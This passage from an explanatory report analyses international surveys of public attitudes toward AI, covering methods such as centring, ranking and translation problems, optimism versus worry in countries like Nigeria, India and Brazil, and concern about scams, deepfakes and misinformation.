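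A person's centred ratings also always add up to zero, so raising one lowers the others. If Sari raises her rating for uncontrollable AI from 3 to 5 next year and changes nothing else, her average rises to 4.67 and her centred rating for scams drops from +1 to +0.33, which makes her seem less worried about scams than before.

Centring does not correct for extreme answering. Ana in São Paulo, also invented, ranks the risks as Sari does but uses the whole scale, answering 5, 3 and 1. Her centred ratings are +2, 0 and −2, as though she saw twice as much difference between the risks as Sari does. Dividing each centred rating by the spread of that person's answers (the standard deviation) removes this effect, but it also removes real differences in how sharply people distinguish risks. Both corrections need each respondent's answers, so neither works on published national percentages.

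### Comparing the order instead of the level

A researcher can also set the levels aside and compare only within-country rankings:

rank of a risk = 1 + the number of risks that score higher in the same country

The table does this for three of Ipsos's technology predictions from 2024, with the percentage who called each likely and its rank.

| Prediction | Indonesia | Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
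| AI will cost many jobs | 85 (1st) | 58 (1st) | 42 (2nd) |
| Robots will look, think and speak like humans | 81 (2nd) | 36 (3rd) | 29 (3rd) |
| My personal data will leak on the internet | 71 (3rd) | 40 (2nd) | 47 (1st) |

The order of the risks within each country is more informative than the size of the figures, which are highest for Indonesia in every row. Job losses come first in Indonesia and Germany, but in Japan data leaks rank above them.

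Neither control-item formula would change these ranks, because each lowers all of a country's figures without changing their order. The ranking within a country therefore holds even if the amount of yes-saying is unknown, as long as yes-saying affects all the items alike. But if people default to "likely" mainly when a question is unfamiliar, futuristic risks will rank too high in countries where few people have heard of AI.

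Ranks also don't show how far apart the items are. In Germany only four points separate data leaks from humanlike robots, so chance could have produced that order. Yes-saying narrows the gaps further. If 48% of a population called everything likely, a true gap of 20 points would shrink to about 10. Rank depends on how the list divides the risks, too. If a pollster replaced a single item on misuse with separate ones on scams, deepfakes and cyberattacks, job loss could fall from second place to fourth without anyone changing their mind.

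Ranking is still the most suitable of these corrections for finding out which risks people put first, because it addresses the order directly and needs only published figures. But it cannot show whether Indonesians worry more than Germans.

### Does the question mean the same thing everywhere?

All these corrections assume that respondents in different countries are answering the same question. Researchers call this property measurement invariance, and they test it with a model of how an attitude becomes an answer:

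answer = a + b × attitude + chance error

Here b is how much the answer rises when the attitude strengthens by one step, and a is the answer when the attitude is at zero. The weakest form of invariance requires only that the same questions belong together in every country, for example that people who worry about voice-cloning also tend to worry about deepfakes. If b is also equal across countries, researchers can compare relationships, such as whether older people worry more in both Kenya and Canada. To compare national averages, they need a to be equal too. Suppose Kenyans and Canadians both have a true worry of 3, and b is 1 for both. If a is 1 in Kenya and 0 in Canada, Kenyans will average 4 and Canadians 3. *Clusters of cultures*, a study of family values in Europe, explains that yes-saying can cause this kind of shift.

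Full invariance is hard to achieve even with well-tested questionnaires. *The Big Five and Big Two personality factors in Mongolia* cites a 19-country study in which a short personality questionnaire met the first two conditions but not the one needed for comparing averages. It also reports that such questionnaires work less well outside rich Western countries, especially in face-to-face interviews, perhaps because people who answer online are better educated. In poorer countries, face-to-face polls may therefore produce less consistent answers than online ones, even though they reach a more representative sample.

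Testing invariance requires several questions about the same worry, but Ipsos asks only one about AI job losses. Without that test, pollsters have to rely on careful translation, and three of the key words are hard to translate. For "risk", a Hindi translator can choose *jokhim*, which is close to the English word, or *khatra*, an everyday word for danger that may draw more alarmed answers. One Swahili term for AI is *akili bandia*, and *bandia* can mean "fake" as well as "artificial". In French, which many West Africans speak, *contrôler* often means to check or inspect, so a question about controlling AI could sound like one about inspecting it. The usual safeguard is to have a second person translate the questionnaire back into English, but *akili bandia* would come back as "artificial intelligence" and the problem would go unnoticed.

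The language of a questionnaire can affect the answers even when the translation is perfect. In a 2006 study of 26 countries, Anne-Wil Harzing found that people chose the middle of the scale more often, and the ends less often, when the questionnaire was in English rather than their native language. A survey that uses English in Nigeria and Portuguese in Brazil could therefore show a difference between the two countries even if their people held the same views.

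Some questions are ambiguous even before translation. Hampson and colleagues asked whether AI would increase or reduce "the control people have over their own lives"; 31% said increase and 31% said reduce. This question is about personal freedom, not whether people can control AI. In the same survey, 41% said AI would increase "the boundary or distinction between truth and lies". Taken literally, this means they expect AI to make lies easier to spot, but some may have meant that telling truth from lies would become a bigger problem. Respondents may also differ in what they understand by "AI", which Dreksler and colleagues call "a varied and shifting concept". One may picture a chatbot, while another thinks of a factory robot or a film villain.

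Pollsters can look for such misunderstandings in test interviews by asking people to explain their answers. But Conrad, Davis and colleagues (2025) report in *Probing in Cognitive Interviews Can Promote Acquiescence* that these follow-up questions can encourage people to agree.

### Lists, open questions and the word "superintelligence"

The Ipsos figures on jobs come from prompted questions, which name an event for people to judge. With an open question, such as "What, if anything, worries you about AI?", people name their own concerns. The two can produce different rankings because open questions measure what is already on people's minds, while prompted questions measure how people judge a danger that has just been described to them. A woman in Lagos who has never thought about AI escaping human control will not mention it unprompted, but she may call it very serious when she sees it on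 a list.

Open questions give respondents no statement to agree with and can reveal harms that the pollster never thought of. They also favour topics in that week's news and respondents who are used to explaining their views. Researchers then have to sort the answers into categories, and a reply such as "cheating" could refer to fraud or to school exams. Prompted questions are easier to compare across countries, but they encourage respondents to agree and miss any harm that isn't on the list.

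The format of a prompted question also affects the answers. According to Pew Research Center, studies have repeatedly found that more people endorse each item when asked about the items one by one than when asked to tick all that apply on a list. A risk could therefore lose support between two surveys only because the format changed. Poushter and colleagues asked people to weigh concern against excitement, which leaves less scope for yes-saying, although an unsure respondent can still choose the middle option. Pew Research Center also reports that people are much less likely to skip a question online than when speaking to an interviewer, so an online survey may record an opinion where a door-to-door survey would have recorded no answer.

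The name a question gives to the technology also affects how people answer. Hampson and colleagues asked people how much they trusted AI in general and three kinds of AI, each with a short definition. They defined the last, superintelligence, as AI "able to surpass the knowledge and capabilities of humans on generally all tasks".

| Term | Trust very much (%) | Trust somewhat (%) | Total (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
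| AI, overall | 11 | 41 | 52 |
| Narrow AI, for specific tasks | 11 | 40 | 51 |
| Artificial general intelligence | 11 | 36 | 46 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 10 | 30 | 40 |

Trust was 12 points lower for superintelligence than for AI overall. Almost all the drop came from people who trusted AI "somewhat", while the small group with strong trust barely shrank. *Ipsos Global Survey* (Hampson et al., 2025) attributes the drop to the terms themselves, which "evoke dystopian visions of machines beyond human control".

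The survey cannot confirm that explanation. Respondents saw a definition with each term, so they may have reacted to the idea of a machine that surpasses them rather than to the word. They also rated all four terms in the same survey, so they may have judged each against the others. To isolate the effect of the word, a pollster could give half the sample only the definition and the other half the same definition with the word "superintelligence". The question was also about trust, and a person can distrust a technology because it seems unreliable rather than dangerous.

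Hampson and colleagues published only the 16-country average for superintelligence, so it is unclear whether the drop was similar everywhere. Trust in AI overall ranged from 76% in Kenya and South Africa to 31% in North America, so it had much more room to fall in the African countries. If one survey asks Kenyans about "AI" and another asks Americans about "superintelligence", part of the gap in their answers may come from the term used.

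## Why optimism about AI does not mean little worry

In most surveys, people in developing countries expect more good from AI than people in the West do. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, report that half of their respondents in emerging economies thought AI's benefits outweigh its risks. In advanced economies, 38% thought so, 37% thought the risks were greater, and 25% saw the two as balanced. People in emerging economies also trusted AI more and felt better about it, even when compared with people of similar age and education in advanced economies. This pattern was strongest in China, India, Nigeria, Egypt and two rich countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

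The 2026 Public First poll of 15 countries produced a similar order. According to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*, Nigeria had the highest net share of people who thought AI would make society better, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil. The United States and Canada were the most negative. Yet just over a third of all respondents ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security.

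Asking people whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks does not measure how much they worry. A student in Lagos may think AI will do more good than harm because a chatbot taught her statistics, and still fear its effect on her brother's job. Across the 47 countries that Gillespie and colleagues studied, 68% of respondents were optimistic about AI and 61% were worried, so at least 29% were both.

### Excited and nervous at once

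Ipsos asks about excitement and nervousness separately in its AI Monitor, so people can agree with both statements. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) describes the two feelings as nearly equal worldwide and reports that people often have both. Among the affluent Indians in the 2026 sample, at least 42% had both feelings.

Excitement and nervousness can also change separately. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows that nervousness in India rose by 14 percentage points between 2024 and 2025, more than in any other country in the Ipsos survey, while excitement rose by only 2 points. Changes in Ipsos's Indian sample may explain some of the rise in nervousness. Excitement in 2025 was highest in Indonesia and China, but fewer than half of respondents in each country were nervous.

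In the survey that Google paid for in autumn 2025, Ipsos (2026) asked people to choose the one of four descriptions that matched their feelings. The table gives the percentage who chose each description.

| Country | Excited | Mostly excited, somewhat concerned | Mostly concerned, somewhat excited | Concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 36 | 44 | 15 | 5 |
| India | 31 | 38 | 22 | 9 |
| Brazil | 27 | 34 | 24 | 14 |
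| United States | 6 | 27 | 34 | 32 |

Excitement outweighed concern for 80% of Nigerians and 33% of Americans. But the share with mixed feelings, shown in the two middle columns, was between 58% and 61% in all four countries. Even in Nigeria, 64% chose an answer that included some concern. A tendency to agree with statements cannot explain these results, because respondents had no statement to agree with. Ipsos recruited its American sample differently from the others, but Canadians, whom it recruited in much the same way as Nigerians, were almost as gloomy.

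### India, Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Indonesia

The best figures on excitement and concern across all five countries come from Poushter and colleagues, who collected them door to door in early 2025. No equally good source exists for the balance of benefits and risks in each country, so the last two columns of the table use an online survey that Kelley, Yang and colleagues ran in July 2019 and describe in *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2021). They asked people who had heard of AI whether it would be mostly good or mostly bad for society in the long term. Their survey did not include Kenya or Indonesia. All figures are percentages.

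| Country | More excited than concerned (2025) | Equally excited and concerned (2025) | More concerned than excited (2025) | AI mostly good for society (2019) | AI mostly bad for society (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 16 | 39 | 19 | 51 | 8 |
| Nigeria | 20 | 36 | 24 | 37 | 4 |
| Kenya | 17 | 43 | 31 | – | – |
| Indonesia | 14 | 49 | 32 | – | – |
| Brazil | 10 | 37 | 48 | 38 | 7 |
| United States | 10 | 38 | 50 | 21 | 17 |

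People who were mainly excited about AI did not outnumber those who were mainly concerned in any of the five countries. The two groups were close in size in India and Nigeria, where many people gave no answer. The concerned group was larger by 14 percentage points in Kenya, 18 in Indonesia and 38 in Brazil, where the gap was almost as large as in the United States. The common view that people in developing countries are enthusiastic about AI comes mostly from online surveys.

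Brazil shows how much the method can matter. In the Google survey, run by Ipsos, 61% of Brazilians were mainly excited, while Pew found only 10%. Pew offered a middle option and Ipsos did not, which accounts for part of the difference. But even if every Brazilian in Pew's middle group had leaned towards excitement, the total would have been only 47%. The most likely reason for the remaining gap is that Ipsos reached a younger and more connected group. In Pew's survey 32% of Brazilians under 35 were mainly concerned, compared with 60% of those aged 50 or over. Among Americans the figures were 47% and 54%. The two national averages are therefore similar, but the gap between young and old is much wider in Brazil.

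In India, differences in wording alone could explain the gap between the two surveys. If the whole middle group leaned towards excitement, 74% of Indians who answered Pew's question would count as mainly excited, and Ipsos found 69%. The same calculation for Nigeria gives at most 70%, still below the 80% that Ipsos found.

Other reports of Nigerian enthusiasm need the same caution. News Express' *Nigeria ranks number one in global AI excitement list* (2026) reports that 77% of Nigerians are excited about AI, the highest share in the world, but the figure covers only internet users. TechCabal's *AI optimism is sky-high in Africa* reports a survey by the FII Institute, a Saudi foundation, in which 92% of Nigerians said AI tools were important in their daily lives, compared with 36% in the United Kingdom. The 92% figure cannot be true of Nigerian adults as a whole, since about a third of them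 told Pew they had heard nothing about AI.

### What worries young Africans and South Asians

A survey of young adults gives a better idea of what hopeful people worry about. The charity Restless Development ran it in March 2026 with researchers from Makerere University in Uganda and the University of Cambridge, and 1,864 people aged 18 to 35 responded. The researchers' article, republished by Stuff (2026), covers Angola, Kenya, India, Nepal, Nigeria, Sierra Leone, Tanzania, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe, with the United Kingdom for comparison.

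The results of Restless Development's *Work, Study & Leisure in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describe a particular group of young people. Most lived in towns and had finished secondary school or university, and about two thirds used AI every day. Some responses came from outside the eleven main countries, so those countries averaged at most 170 people each, and differences of a few points between them mean little.

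Nearly 80% of the respondents expected AI to improve education and learning, and half expected it to improve their job and economic prospects within five years. So far, only 14% had earned money directly from AI tools. In each country, between 32% and 50% were concerned about AI's effect on their future income. A 25-year-old looking for work in Kampala may well hold both views, because a chatbot that helps her write applications could also do some of the work she is applying for.

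The respondents' hopes and worries were often about different things. Restless Development's *Youth AI Survey 2026 Launch Webinar Event Overview* (2026) reports that they were optimistic about education and employment but more concerned about online safety. Their biggest concerns included who owns their data and how much power AI companies have. Many also worried about false information and AI's effect on the environment, and some were concerned about the treatment of the people who work behind the scenes on AI systems.

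In their comments, respondents raised harms that many questionnaires leave out. Some called AI tools "Americanised". A student in Zimbabwe complained that developers train the tools on major world languages and neglect Shona, which about 14 million people speak. A Ugandan woman said AI can barely handle Luganda spelling and grammar and makes more mistakes when she asks about her own culture. A 21-year-old student in rural Uganda said "AI is making us dumb". Others feared being left out. In every African country except Nigeria, more than half of respondents said the high cost of mobile data limited their access to AI.

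Daily AI users, too, worried most about data ownership and the power of companies, and they worried more than non-users about almost every subject. The exception was mental health, which worried non-users slightly more. Restless Development suggests that frequent use exposes people to risks and warnings they would otherwise miss. It may also be that people interested in technology both use it more and read more about its dangers. A single survey cannot separate these explanations.

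Women in most of the ten developing countries were more concerned than men, above all about who owns their data. But the largest reported gap was in the United Kingdom, where 68% of young women and 29% of young men were strongly concerned about data ownership. Ethical objections also did more to limit AI use among British respondents, while cost and poor connections were the main obstacles elsewhere.

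### What has changed since 2019

The difference in mood is older than ChatGPT. Kelley and colleagues report that in the 2019 World Risk Poll, which Neudert and colleagues analysed, 41% of people expected AI mostly to help people in their country over the next 20 years and 30% expected it mostly to harm them. People in Asia were more favourable than average, and people in Western countries were less favourable.

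Kelley and colleagues surveyed 10,005 people in Australia, Brazil, Canada, France, India, Nigeria, South Korea and the United States. In one open question, they asked what feelings or emotions came to mind when people heard the phrase "artificial intelligence". They then sorted the replies into groups, and one reply could belong to several. The table shows the percentage of replies in the two groups most relevant here.

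| Country | Exciting | Worrying |
|---|---|---|
| India | 36 | 9 |
| Nigeria | 25 | 11 |
| Brazil | 23 | 21 |
| France | 10 | 31 |
| United States | 15 | 30 |
| Canada | 14 | 33 |

Politeness might have produced this pattern, but a tendency to agree with whatever a survey says could not have. The researchers warn that members of Indian panels are unusually likely to give answers they think will make a good impression. The panels in Brazil, India and Nigeria were also much younger than the others, with average ages of 30 to 34, compared with 43 or 44 in the Western countries. Men made up 70% of the Indian respondents.

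People who were hopeful about AI still expected specific harms. Only 4% of Nigerians thought AI would be mostly bad for society, but their most common answer, at 48%, was that it could turn out either way. At least half of the respondents in every country except India, where the figure was 31%, thought AI would leave them with less privacy.

No pollster has asked comparable samples these questions again, so the size of any change since 2019 is unknown. The order of the countries has stayed much the same. India and Nigeria were much more optimistic than the West in 2019 and still are, though Nigeria now usually ranks first instead of India. Brazil was already the most worried of the three developing countries in 2019.

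Ipsos places the largest recent shift in attitudes between its 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT appeared, and has seen little movement since. That is the average across countries, which hides changes such as India's jump in nervousness. Hope and worry can also rise together. According to Stanford HAI, the share of people worldwide who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% to 59% between 2024 and 2025, while nervousness rose slightly, to 52%.

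### Why the mood differs

Commentators and researchers usually attribute the greater optimism in developing countries to younger populations, expected gains in health and schooling, direct use of AI, media coverage or trust in government. Researchers have tested the effect of age. They have also found that use and trust correlate with optimism, but the correlations don't show which causes which. They have tested the explanations involving health, schooling or the media much less.

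Age explains very little of the gap in concern about AI between the United States and India. Although younger people tend to be more positive about AI, 47% of Americans under 35 were mainly concerned, compared with 50% of Americans overall and 19% of Indians. If all American adults were under 35, the gap would shrink only from 31 points to 28. Poushter and colleagues also found no statistically significant age gap in India, Indonesia, Kenya or Nigeria. Young people's optimism can also fade. Gizmodo's *Gen Z’s Use of AI Is Plateauing as Youth Feel Less Hopeful* describes a Gallup poll of more than 1,500 people aged 14 to 29, in which even daily users had become more sceptical of AI.

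Differences in education and internet access should, if anything, make people in developing countries more worried about AI. In many countries, people with less education or less internet access are more concerned, as Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025) show in *Concern and excitement about AI*, and developing countries have more such people. Something else must outweigh these effects in India and Nigeria.

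Expected gains are a more promising explanation. Gillespie and colleagues raise the possibility that AI offers people in emerging economies a greater improvement on what they have now. A clinic with no radiologist has more to gain from software that reads X-rays than a hospital with five. In a 2019 survey by Kelley and colleagues, 78% of Nigerian respondents expected AI to improve healthcare, compared with 56% of all respondents.

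If health and schooling explained the optimism, the gap between developing countries and the United States should be widest on those subjects. Ipsos asked what effect AI is already having on various parts of life. The table gives the percentage who saw a major or minor positive effect.

| AI's effect on how people | Nigeria | India | Brazil | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep information and systems secure | 81 | 63 | 62 | 28 |
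| Make decisions | 82 | 69 | 63 | 36 |
| Learn | 90 | 73 | 72 | 45 |
| Work | 88 | 70 | 70 | 46 |
| Identify and treat diseases | 80 | 66 | 61 | 46 |
| Do everyday tasks | 89 | 70 | 69 | 49 |
| Get information | 90 | 70 | 70 | 55 |
| Make progress and innovate | 89 | 72 | 71 | 55 |

The gap on learning is wide, which fits the explanation. The gap on disease is among the narrowest, and might be narrower still if 29% of Americans had not answered "don't know". The widest gap is on security, where poorer countries have no obvious reason to gain most. Nigerians, Indians and Brazilians were more positive than Americans about everything on the list, so a general liking for AI may be shaping their views of particular uses, rather than the reverse. The questions were also about present effects, and people may hope for more from AI in medicine than they have seen so far.

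In online surveys, countries where more people use AI tend to be more optimistic about it. TechAfrica News (2025) reports research by Cisco and the OECD in which India, Brazil, Mexico and South Africa had the highest levels of both use and trust. In the Google survey, 88% of Nigerians, 86% of Indians and 71% of Brazilians had used an AI tool in the past year, compared with 54% of Americans. Across that survey's 21 countries, the correlation between the share who had used AI and the share who were mainly excited works out at 0.83. But people who already like AI are more likely to try it, and the samples in poorer countries over-represent AI users. Across whole populations, AI use rises strongly with national income, according to Stanford HAI. Use therefore cannot explain why Indians as a whole, most of whom have heard little or nothing about AI, are less concerned than Americans.

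The evidence on individuals is mixed as well. In many of the countries Pew surveyed, people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely to be mainly excited about it. In South Korea, 39% of people who had heard a lot were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. But daily users in the youth survey worried more than non-users about most harms. Both findings can be true if experience makes people more enthusiastic about AI in general and more aware of particular problems with it.

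Media coverage could matter because few people form their first impression of AI by using it. When Kelley and colleagues asked people where they had learned about AI, 45% named social media, 42% television reports and 40% films or television shows, while only 13% mentioned using products that contain it. The researchers link the worry in Western countries to claims that popular media there emphasise threats. Some of the studies they cite suggest otherwise, including one that found more optimism than pessimism in the *New York Times*' AI coverage over the years. A proper test would compare coverage with opinion in the same countries. CARMA (2026), a media analysis company, has gathered such data from 6,006 news articles in 45 markets and a survey of 6,300 people in 19 of the world's larger economies. With 300 or 400 respondents per country, the survey could detect only large differences in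 opinion.

Across Pew's 25 countries, trust in government statistically accounts for about a quarter of the variation in concern about AI. The correlation between the share of people who trust their own country to regulate AI and the share who are mainly concerned is −0.51. Within 19 of the countries, people who were mainly excited trusted their own country more than people who were mainly concerned did (81% and 69% in Indonesia, 48% and 33% in Brazil). Poushter and colleagues found no significant difference of this kind in India, Kenya or Nigeria. In India that may be because 89% of all adults trusted their country, which leaves few distrustful people to compare. Nigeria is harder to explain, since Nigerians trusted their country about as little as Americans did (46% and 44%) but were half as likely to be mainly concerned about AI.

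## Scams, deepfakes, false information and other misuse

People who are hopeful about AI may still fear that someone will use it to rob or deceive them. Two large online surveys asked people to judge misuse alongside other harms, to learn which they feared most. In both, most people in every country surveyed were concerned about misuse, but the results conflict on whether people in developing countries worry as much as people in the West.

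### Thirteen harms in 47 countries

Gillespie and colleagues asked how concerned people were about 13 possible negative outcomes of AI, and whether they had experienced or observed each one.

| Negative outcome | Concerned (%) | Experienced or observed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity risks | 85 | 44 |
| Loss of human interaction | 83 | 55 |
| False or misleading information | 82 | 52 |
| Loss of skills, dependency on AI | 82 | 48 |
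| Loss of privacy or intellectual property | 82 | 41 |
| Manipulation or harmful use | 81 | 40 |
| Job loss | 80 | 42 |
| System failure | 79 | 46 |
| Human rights undermined | 79 | 34 |
| Inaccurate outcomes | 77 | 54 |
| Disadvantage from unequal access to AI | 76 | 40 |
| Environmental impact | 69 | 34 |
| Bias or unfair treatment | 68 | 31 |

Cybersecurity risks, such as hacking and malware, rank first by only two points, and the top seven harms are within five points of each other. The figures include fairly mild worry, because the researchers counted everyone who was concerned at least "to a moderate extent", the middle of a five-point scale.

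Gillespie and colleagues call these harms "areas of universal concern". Across the whole list, 78% of people in emerging economies and 79% in advanced ones were concerned. A majority was concerned in every country, from 67% in China to 87% in Greece. Concern also differed little by age, income or education, so the young, educated panels in poorer countries may distort this result less than they distort figures on AI use. The panels still leave out people without internet access.

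Countries differed more in how they ranked the risks. In almost every country, the top worry was cybersecurity or the loss of human contact, such as no longer being able to speak to a person at a company. In China, Egypt, Nigeria, South Africa and Saudi Arabia, though, job loss came first or shared first place. Four of those five are developing countries. But Brazil, India and Mexico followed the same pattern as Germany and the United States. Bias or environmental damage came last in all 47 countries.

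Experience of these harms was slightly more common in emerging economies (46%) than in advanced ones (40%). The gap was wider for job loss (46% against 34%). The researchers did not publish the same split for cybercrime or false information, but their country charts suggest that concern does not closely follow experience. India ranked in the lower half of the 47 countries for concern about cybersecurity problems but near the top for experience of them. Respondents in China were the least concerned, despite fairly high experience, and those in Portugal were the most concerned, though their experience was below average.

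However, "experienced or observed" is a loose measure, because it covers both people who lost their savings to a hacker and people who only saw such a case on the news.

### Eight concerns in 21 countries

In the autumn 2025 survey for Google, Ipsos asked people to rate eight concerns from 1 (not at all concerning) to 10 (extremely concerning). The table gives the average rating in six of the 21 countries, with each concern's rank within the country in brackets.

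| Concern | India | Nigeria | South Africa | Brazil | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad actors using AI for harmful or illegal activities | 6.69 (5) | 7.04 (2) | 7.39 (4) | 7.60 (1) | 8.15 (1) | 7.57 (6) |
| Scams, deepfakes and false information | 6.61 (6) | 6.52 (6) | 7.16 (6) | 6.95 (4) | 8.09 (2) | 7.92 (2) |
| Weaker thinking and writing skills | 6.74 (3=) | 7.26 (1) | 7.57 (1) | 7.00 (2) | 8.06 (3) | 7.93 (1) |
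| Loss of data privacy | 6.76 (2) | 6.87 (3) | 7.29 (5) | 6.91 (6) | 7.88 (4) | 7.74 (5) |
| Job losses and heavier demands on workers | 6.74 (3=) | 6.68 (5) | 7.50 (2) | 6.96 (3) | 7.60 (5=) | 7.82 (4) |
| Harm to artists and creativity | 6.80 (1) | 6.77 (4) | 7.42 (3) | 6.92 (5) | 7.60 (5=) | 7.84 (3) |
| Errors or bias in accessibility tools | 6.47 (8) | 6.23 (7=) | 6.78 (8) | 6.57 (7=) | 7.42 (7) | 7.45 (7) |
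| Bias in medical and other data | 6.48 (7) | 6.23 (7=) | 6.80 (7) | 6.57 (7=) | 7.07 (8) | 7.20 (8) |

Every average is above the middle of the scale, so concern is widespread here too, but it is much stronger in the United States and Britain. On scams, deepfakes and false information, 43% of Americans chose the maximum of 10, compared with 28% of Brazilians, 26% of Nigerians and 16% of Indians. Every Western sample in the survey scored higher on this concern than all six developing countries, except that Spain scored below Mexico.

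Yes-saying probably doesn't explain the gap, since it would probably raise the scores in developing countries. The different recruitment of the American sample can't explain it either, since Britons were almost as concerned as Americans. The Nigerian average is low partly because 13% of Nigerians chose 1, compared with 2% of Americans, but without those Nigerians it would still be only about 7.3.

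The ranks are more mixed. Scams, deepfakes and false information came second in Mexico and Argentina as well as in Britain and the United States, and sixth in Ireland as well as in India, Nigeria and South Africa. In India, only 0.19 points separate the first concern from the sixth, so chance could easily have produced the order there.

Neither survey shows whether people fear scams more than deepfakes. Ipsos combined fraud, deepfakes and false information in a single item. Gillespie and colleagues counted deepfakes as a form of false information and had no separate item for scams. Neither survey covered Kenya or Indonesia.

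### Scams and cybercrime

In a seven-country survey, people in developing and emerging economies were more likely than those in advanced economies to expect AI to have a major effect on online scams, cybercrime and the spread of false information (Theodule, 2024). *Globally, People Expect AI to Increase Fake News and Information* presents the survey, conducted in October 2023 for the Project Liberty Institute among 14,220 adults in Brazil, China, France, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Overall, 62% expected a major effect on online scams and cybercrime, and 61% expected one on the spread of false information. In South Africa, the figures were 74% and 71%.

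This seems to contradict the Google survey, in which South Africans found scams, deepfakes and false information less concerning than Britons did. Sampling is unlikely to be the main reason, because both surveys were online and reached mainly urban, educated people in South Africa. The Google survey measured concern, but the answers that Theodule describes as worries came from a question about what AI would affect. South Africans may be certain that AI will bring more fraud without being especially alarmed by it. Yes-saying may also have raised the South African figures on expectations.

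More people expected AI to be misused than expected it to have a major effect on jobs (a median of 53% across the seven countries). In South Africa the difference was small, with 68% expecting a major effect on jobs, compared with 71% for false information.

In a 2024 poll of Brazil, India, Indonesia, South Africa and the United States, 80% of respondents feared AI-driven cyberattacks, about the same as the 81% who worried about job losses from automation, according to The Elders. They give no figures by country, but even if every American respondent had feared cyberattacks, the average for the four developing countries would still be about 75%. Only 60% of all respondents saw AI as a significant threat, so at least a fifth of respondents feared AI-driven cyberattacks without considering AI a significant threat. People may have agreed more readily when the question named a specific danger.

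Concern may also be lower in the Google survey because many people see AI as a protection against crime. Ipsos asked respondents to rate how promising AI is for preventing scams, fraud and cyberattacks, also from 1 to 10.

| Country | Promise of AI against scams, fraud and cyberattacks | Concern about scams, deepfakes and false information |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 7.69 | 6.52 |
| Brazil | 7.37 | 6.95 |
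| South Africa | 7.12 | 7.16 |
| India | 7.09 | 6.61 |
| United Kingdom | 6.54 | 7.92 |
| United States | 5.73 | 8.09 |

The two scales are not strictly comparable, but the countries differed widely. Of the six nationalities, Nigerians were the most hopeful about AI as a defence and the least concerned about it as a source of deception, while Americans were the least hopeful and the most concerned. Nigerians also rated AI highly for almost every other purpose, so their answers here may reflect a general liking for AI more than experience of software that blocks fraud.

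### Deepfakes and elections

In late 2023, only 30% of respondents in 21 countries knew of deepfakes, while 63% had heard of ChatGPT, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *New SRI/PEARL survey now published, reveals worldwide public opinion about AI*. The countries included Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Pakistan and South Africa. Most respondents would therefore have first heard of deepfakes from a survey question about them. Awareness has probably grown since.

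Gillespie and colleagues found that 64% of people surveyed across 47 countries were concerned that AI-generated content or bots were manipulating elections. 70% said they found it hard to trust online information because they could not tell whether it was real, and only 47% were confident that they could identify false information made with AI. All three questions were statements to agree or disagree with, a format that encourages people to agree. The researchers did not publish the election figure by country, so it is unclear whether Nigerians or Brazilians worry about this more than Canadians.

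*The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) has more detailed figures for the United States. It describes a May 2026 survey in which Americans could agree with any of 16 criticisms of AI companies. The most common criticism, at 39%, was that people had used the companies' products to spread misinformation or fake content, followed by the threat to jobs at 38%. Americans seem to rank false information about level with job loss, as respondents in the Melbourne survey did.

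In another American survey of 1,000 adults, four in five worried about AI's role in misinformation during the 2024 presidential election. *The origin of public concerns over AI supercharging misinformation* reports that this worry was linked to following the news, especially on television, but not to their own use of AI tools. This is a correlation in one country, but it suggests that people can become worried about deepfakes without encountering any.

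A British survey by researchers from Oxford and the Turing Institute found a similar pattern. CTech, an Israeli technology news site, reports that 94.3% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned about deepfakes, but only 15% said they had come across harmful ones and 5.7% had seen political ones. People may also not recognise the deepfakes they see. Cooke (2026) reports research by the British think tank Demos in which 39% of respondents were unsure whether they had seen a deepfake, 43% were not confident they could identify one, and 38% were confident.

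Such data on exposure are rare. *Behind the Deepfake* (2024) explains that most researchers have used controlled experiments to test how well deepfakes deceive people or how well people detect them. Researchers know much less about what people encounter in daily life.

A deepfake can damage a politician even if it has nothing to do with voting. Fortune (2024) describes one that showed an opposition lawmaker in Bangladesh, a conservative Muslim-majority country, wearing a bikini. The same video might attract little notice in Australia, so the harm depends partly on local norms. The Munich Security Conference cites an estimate that about 90% of all deepfakes are sexually explicit images or videos of women made without their consent. Neither the Melbourne list nor the Google list has a separate item for this harm, so respondents who feared it most could report it only under a broader heading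 such as "manipulation or harmful use".

### Phone payments, private messages and weak redress

There is good reason to expect people in some developing countries to fear misuse more than people in the West do, partly because of how they pay. In Kenya, many people send money through M-Pesa, a mobile phone service, and in India and Brazil instant bank transfers by phone are routine. Suppose a fraudster clones a son's voice and asks his father in Kisumu for hospital money. The father can send it within seconds, and an accomplice can withdraw the cash from a nearby shop before the father calls his son back. If he had paid by credit card, the card company might have been able to reverse the payment.

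Victims in developing countries may also find the loss harder to bear. By the World Bank's income thresholds, $100 is between 2% and 9% of the average yearly income in a lower-middle-income country. A victim may have no insurance and live far from a police unit that investigates online fraud. If the bank or phone company blames the customer for approving the payment, suing could cost more than the sum stolen.

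False information is harder to correct when it spreads through private messages. Journalists can see a false video on a public website, check it and publish a correction. If the video spreads through family groups on WhatsApp, outsiders cannot see it, and each recipient gets it from someone they trust. A correction may never reach those groups, or it may be in English when the video was in Hausa or Bengali.

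The surveys give little support to the plausible idea that phone payments and weak redress make people more afraid of scams. If they did, concern should be higher in India, Nigeria and Brazil than in the United States and Britain, but in the Google survey it was lower in all three. Perhaps the people on online panels are better protected than their poorer neighbours, or perhaps people who have dealt with fraudulent calls for years do not expect AI to make them much worse. Neither the Melbourne nor the Google results show whether people who pay by phone worry more than people in the same country who use cash, so the link remains an assumption.

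### Worry compared with recorded cases

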